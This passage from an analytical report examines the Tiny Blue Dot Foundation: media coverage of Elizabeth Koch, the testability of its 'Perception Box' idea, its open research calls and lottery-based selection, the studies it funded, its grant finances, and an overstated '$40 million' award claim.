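The idea reached a wide audience on 23 February 2023, when The New York Times published Brooks Barnes's profile of Koch, *The Billionaire's Daughter Knows What You're Thinking*. Barnes described the burden of her surname and her programme for helping people let go of fixed ideas about themselves. One associate called her "uniquely suited to lead conversations about bridging divides". A publicist had pitched the profile, and The Nation's *Why the Media Just Can't Stop Whitewashing the Koch Family* dismissed it as little more than a rewritten publicist's pitch.

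The Nation's more serious complaint concerned Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University who praised Koch's work in the profile. Unlikely Collaborators had funded her laboratory and was paying her as an adviser. The Times disclosed this only later, in an editor's note. The Unlikely Collaborators Foundation's largest grant in 2024, $799,000, also went to Northeastern, though it is unclear from Grantable whether the money was for her laboratory.

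Koch told Barnes that she was "apolitical", as she had told Quartz in 2018. Goddard (2023), in *The 'Apolitical' Heiress Who Isn't*, objected that she had given tens of thousands of dollars to Republican politicians and the Koch Industries political action committee. The Nation traces such donations until at least 2012. They cast doubt on whether she has been apolitical for her whole adult life, but they are weak evidence about her views in 2023 and weaker evidence about the foundation. Tiny Blue Dot reported no lobbying or political spending in 2022, and Unlikely Giving forbids recipients, in its grant letters, to use its money for either.

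*Koch Heiress' Project Gets $60M Tax-Free From Family Network* (Shugerman, 2023), published in The Daily Beast in December, reported that the Koch network had started a tax-exempt organisation to channel money to Elizabeth Koch. Sumability's summary of the article, *Koch Family Network Donates $60 Million to Elizabeth Koch's Nonprofit*, says the organisation was Unlikely Giving, which had previously operated as Zero Zero One and given to other Koch groups. An expert said the size of the $60 million donation "raises eyebrows".

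The $60 million was the 2022 total, and all of it went to the two Unlikely Collaborators organisations, not to Tiny Blue Dot. They also received $25 million from Tiny Blue Dot, for a total of $85 million that year. According to the summary, Unlikely Collaborators gave away less than $600,000. That is a weak criticism of organisations in their first year of returns, but by the end of 2024 the two had accumulated $188 million and spent only $21.6 million in three years.

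### Testing the idea

The foundation requires each project to have "specific, measurable, and realistic aims". This is its answer to the objection that the Perception Box, a metaphor trademarked by the foundation's founder, is too loose to test scientifically. Christof Koch said in 2022 that grantees would measure how well their techniques worked and track the effects in the brain. A trial can compare people who learn a breathing exercise with people who don't, and record their anxiety, curiosity and brain activity, without relying on the metaphor.

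That defence works for the techniques but not for the box itself. If the exercise reduces anxiety but leaves curiosity unchanged, the foundation's statement provides no way to decide whether the walls have expanded. It describes expansion as feeling open, joyful, connected and kind, so almost any improvement can count as expansion, and a failed trial is evidence only against the exercise. The description also fits states that few people would want to encourage, such as a manic episode, in which someone may feel joyful, connected and full of possibility while making ruinous decisions.

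Christof Koch has sometimes presented the Perception Box as more than a label. Tucson Weekly quotes him as wanting research to "characterize the perception box and its boundaries in the brain". To do that, researchers would need a scale for how expanded a person's box is. They would have to show that the qualities the scale combines, such as curiosity, compassion and a sense of agency, rise and fall together, and that it predicts something existing questionnaires on anxiety or openness do not. Other broad ideas in psychology, such as resilience, became more useful once researchers had built scales for them and argued about the results.

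Researchers can measure anxiety or curiosity in an afternoon, but nobody has specified how to combine such measurements into the size of a Perception Box. Until someone does, research funded by Tiny Blue Dot can produce good evidence about meditation or breathing exercises without showing that the box is more than a name for their effects. The old aim, if it meant Φ, had the opposite weakness, because Φ had an exact definition but there was no way to calculate it.

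## Open research calls, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 call changed both how the foundation chose research and what the research was about. Until then, it had funded institutions it picked itself, several of them tied to its advisers. It now also invites researchers in almost any country to compete for up to $900,000 over three years, and by August 2026 it had funded about 45 studies this way. The foundation continued to make grants outside the calls, and in 2024 it still spent more than half of the money on them.

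### From letter to award

An applicant first submits a letter of intent, a short form whose main part is a 600-word summary of the study. Foundation staff and a panel of advisers read the letters and invite up to 30 applicants to write a full proposal of roughly ten pages, which goes to outside reviewers. According to Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Letter of Intent (LOI) Instructions*, applicants who are rejected at the first stage get no feedback because there are too many of them.

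The outside review is double-blind, so reviewers and applicants don't know each other's identities. According to Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *FAQs*, reviewers may sometimes guess who an applicant is. This is most likely in small fields, where only one or two laboratories use a particular method.

For the third round, reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 4 on relevance, approach and impact, and the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation then chose the winners partly by lot. It had found that reviewers often give their highest scores to safe, incremental proposals, so it planned to draw at random from a small group of top proposals. If the best 15 of 30 proposals went into a draw for 10 places, each would have a two-in-three chance regardless of its rank, and the other 15 would have none. The lottery therefore helps a risky proposal only if reviewers rank it high enough to enter the draw. The foundation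 also kept the right to pick some projects directly for their relevance to its mission, and its award announcement did not distinguish these from the winners of the draw.

Applicants must state testable hypotheses, calculate how many participants they need and plan to share their data. Finalists in the third round also had to preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In its instructions for the fourth round, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation told applicants to take particular care with psychedelic trials. Participants can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, and those who expect it to help may report that it did. Brain measurements strengthen a proposal but are optional, even though the foundation describes the programme as neuroscience.

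The $900,000 includes overhead, the share a university keeps for administration and other general costs. The foundation limits overhead to 15% of a project's direct costs, so a $900,000 grant with the maximum overhead leaves about $783,000 for research.

### The rounds

The foundation has completed four rounds and opened a fifth. Psychedelic Health's *European psychedelic research receives Tiny Blue Dot Foundation funding* (2023) covered the first awards, and Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2026) announced the latest.

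| Call opened | Awards announced | Applications | Projects | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | June 2023 | Hundreds | 11 | — |
| October 2023 | July 2024 | More than 200 | 12 | — |
| September 2024 | July 2025 | Close to 300 | 11 | $9 million |
| September 2025 | August 2026 | — | 11 | $9 million |
| September 2026 | — | — | — | — |

Fewer than 6% of applicants succeeded in the second round and about 4% in the third. Most unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the letter stage. Each round had no more than 30 full proposals, so applicants who reached that stage had a better than one-in-three chance of success.

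The first two rounds mainly concerned adults. The 2023 projects included heated yoga, mindfulness training for chronic pain, and a programme to build trust between police officers and Black residents of Flint, Michigan. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2024) shifted the emphasis to children and adolescents for the third round. In July 2025, Tiny Blue Dot Foundation (2025) announced 11 projects, nine of which were about children, teenagers or young adults. For the fourth round, full proposals were due on 2 March 2026 and decisions in June, but the foundation did not announce the awards until 27 August. It opened the fifth call days later, with letters due on 5 October.

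The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation listed 11 projects in its third round in July 2025, but in September it counted 12 and mentioned a study of saunas that was not on the July list. It may have added a project over the summer.

One of the third-round awards went to the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, which the foundation's adviser Alexander Bystritsky heads. Its lead researcher is Nicco Reggente, almost certainly the Niccolo Reggente whom the foundation paid as a contractor in 2019. Under the rules, the outside reviewers should not have known whose proposal it was, which is better protection than the institute's earlier direct grants had. But the panel of advisers helps screen the letters, and the foundation can bypass the lottery, so blind review does not rule out an advantage for an adviser's institute.

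### Five of the studies

At the University of Melbourne, Marta Garrido's team is investigating whether people with psychosis balance prior beliefs and sensory information differently from other people. A person who gives too much weight to expectations might hear a voice in random noise. The researchers combine brain scans with decision-making tasks. Of the five studies, this one is closest to the foundation's account of the Perception Box as a set of priors. The study doesn't test a treatment, though it could lead to new ones.

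Kim Kuypers at Maastricht University is studying breathwork for social anxiety. Her team will compare slow-paced breathing exercises with an online therapy that combines high-intensity breathing and psychotherapy. Unless both groups receive the same psychotherapy, any difference in results could come from the psychotherapy rather than the breathing.

Sonja Lyubomirsky at the University of California, Riverside, is studying whether attentive, supportive listening improves the well-being and health of the listener as well as the speaker, using psychological and biological measures. She is also studying whether it broadens their perspectives. If such listening works, it would be the kind of widely accessible technique the foundation wants.

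At New York University, Amy Slep is running a randomised controlled trial of a therapy in which anxious children practise doing things independently every day. The idea is that overprotective parenting weakens children's belief that they can cope, and that repeated experience of coping can restore it. Random assignment matters because many children become less anxious as they get older, even without therapy.

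Etzel Cardeña at Lund University in Sweden is using artificial intelligence to sort people's written or spoken accounts of non-ordinary states of consciousness. He will combine the resulting groups with an existing classification by experts. The software may group accounts by their wording rather than by the experiences they describe. Two meditators from the same tradition could use the same words for different experiences, while a meditator and a person on psilocybin could describe similar experiences in different terms.

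It is early for results because the first-round projects began receiving money in the second half of 2023, so a full three-year study would have finished in 2026 at the earliest. The foundation expected preliminary findings from the third round by late 2026, in peer-reviewed papers and public reports. In its 2024 and 2025 announcements, it described the studies' aims but reported no findings.

### Grants paid

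The announcements give the value of awards that the foundation will pay over several years, while its tax returns list what it paid in each calendar year. The figures below come from Grantable and follow the year of payment. Kindora lists the same figures a year late, as it does for Unlikely Giving.

| Year | Grants | Amount paid | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | $8,341,358 | $96.3 million |
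| 2021 | 9 | $11,064,843 | $107.8 million |
| 2022 | 14 | $36,136,033 | $75.3 million |
| 2023 | 14 | $6,261,990 | $75.8 million |
| 2024 | 24 | $7,226,340 | $79.2 million |

Excluding the $25 million for the Unlikely Collaborators Foundation in 2022, Tiny Blue Dot's giving fell by more than 40% in 2023, the year of the first open-call awards. This is mainly because Tiny Blue Dot pays these awards in instalments. The 2023 return, which Siviq reproduces, lists only five grants as awards from the call, totalling $921,173, or 15% of the year's giving. Three were for about $75,000 each, and the same three projects received about $300,000 each in 2024.

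The share of open-call studies in 2024 is harder to work out because the foundation used the label "Science of Perception Box study" loosely. It gave the label to 21 of its 24 grants, worth $4.7 million, but only 15 of those match projects it had announced as winners.

| 2024 grants | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners announced in 2023 | 10 | $2,633,206 | 36.4% |
| Winners announced in 2024 | 5 | $599,638 | 8.3% |
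| Other grants with the Perception Box label | 6 | $1,501,894 | 20.8% |
| Grants without the label | 3 | $2,491,602 | 34.5% |

Open-call studies received $3.2 million (45%) and direct grants received $4.0 million (55%). One of the six labelled grants outside the calls gave $526,044 to the Allen Institute, Christof Koch's other employer, to map the brain cells that psilocybin activates in mice. Another went to the University of Zurich's psychiatric hospital for a project the foundation had first funded in July 2022, before its first open call.

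Two more of the six grants, worth $300,000 together, went to the University of California, Santa Barbara, to test whether conscious experience depends on quantum processes. The return swaps the title of one with that of a virtual-reality study in Spain, but the descriptions make clear which is which. The subject is close to the field of Hartmut Neven, the adviser who runs Google's quantum laboratory, but the return doesn't connect him with the grants.

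Most of the money without the label went to the drug developer Usona Institute, which received $2.2 million, nearly a third of the year's total, for late-stage trials of psilocybin for major depression and early work on 5-MeO-DMT. The other two grants were $276,602 towards building Floresta Project's retreat centre and $15,000 for a consciousness conference in Arizona.

The foundation awarded at least $1.9 million in 2022 for detecting or treating disorders of consciousness, but made no such grants in 2023 or 2024. Massachusetts General Hospital, one of the 2022 recipients, was by then receiving money to study heated yoga.

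### Finances in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the foundation had $5.6 million in revenue and $7.5 million in expenses. In 2024 revenue was $5.8 million and expenses were $8.8 million. Most of the revenue came from Unlikely Giving, which contributed $5 million a year. The foundation's assets still grew in both years, probably because its investments gained value, which does not count as revenue until the foundation sells them. In 2024 its qualifying payments came to $8.6 million, almost two and a half times the legal minimum of $3.5 million.

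Continuing the open calls at this level will raise the foundation's spending. If each round costs $9 million and lasts three years, three rounds will overlap at any time and together cost about $9 million a year, more than all the foundation's grants in 2024. With direct grants and running costs at their 2024 level, total spending would reach $14.6 million. After another $5 million contribution, the foundation would still have to cover $9.6 million a year, or 12% of its assets, which is more than investments can be expected to earn reliably. It can afford that for several years, but to continue indefinitely it would need larger contributions or fewer direct grants.

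### The $40 million claim

When it opened the fourth round in September 2025, the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation said that since 2023 it had "awarded over $40 million to 34 projects worldwide". That figure is too high for 34 projects. With awards capped at $900,000 each, they could total at most $30.6 million. The foundation had reported $9 million for the 11 third-round awards, which lowers the maximum to $29.7 million.

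According to its tax returns, the foundation had paid the announced winners only about $4.2 million by the end of 2024. That doesn't disprove the claim, because "awarded" can include instalments promised but not yet paid. But the $29.7 million already includes promised instalments, so they can't explain the missing $10 million.

The most likely explanation is that the total includes direct grants. These came to $9.3 million in 2023 and 2024, which raises the maximum to $39 million. A few more in the first eight months of 2025 could have raised it above $40 million. If so, the foundation had committed about $40 million to all its work since 2023, and someone then attributed the whole amount to the 34 open-call projects.

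A mistake over dates is another possible explanation, but a less likely one, because the foundation has its own accounts and doesn't need to rely on Kindora's database. Kindora lists the 2022 and 2023 grants under 2023 and 2024, and they add up to $42.4 million. That total includes the $25 million for Unlikely Collaborators, which did not fund any research project.

The announcement contains other small errors. The three rounds it lists add up to 35 projects, and it describes the studies as being on "five continents" but lists countries on only four. A fair estimate for the open calls at that date is $28 million to $30 million. The lower figure assumes that the earlier awards were about as large as those of the third round.

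### The first and latest calls compared

In October 2022 the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation wanted researchers to develop techniques for expanding the Perception Box, measure how well they worked and track their basis in the brain. In its 2026 call, the foundation also seeks to learn how the box "gets constructed, and how it evolves", and how the underlying mechanisms "give rise to subjective, conscious experience", according to *Tiny Blue Dot Fndn*, the University at Albany's summary of the call for its researchers.

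Under the scoring guidelines for the third round, a proposal could score above 2 out of 4 for relevance only if it developed or tested an intervention with measurable results. Applicants who wanted to use philosophy, mathematical models or laboratory animals had to justify doing so. A year later, the letter form for the fourth round included a "conceptual stage" category for philosophical inquiry and exploratory research. The foundation also invited proposals on the mechanisms and development of the Perception Box, as well as its modification.

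The foundation had already funded some basic research before it changed the wording, including Garrido's psychosis study and Cardeña's classification. A first-round project at the University of Vienna concerns whether people need the psychedelic experience to benefit from the drug, so it bears on what conscious experience contributes to recovery. If people don't need it, researchers might be able to provide the treatment without the psychedelic experience.

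The 2026 call therefore only partly restores basic consciousness research to the programme. It gives researchers a clearer reason to propose studies of how beliefs shape experience, but the grants are still meant to produce and test techniques, each based on "a testable neural or psychological model". The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation wants to know how mechanisms produce experience, but in its account of the Perception Box it also warns that explaining experience by reducing it to its parts may keep researchers from finding the most useful interventions.

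The older work on detecting consciousness doesn't clearly fit the new call. A test for awareness in an unresponsive patient doesn't depend on the patient's beliefs, so it would be hard to present as research on the Perception Box. The foundation could still pay for such a test with a direct grant, as it did in 2022.
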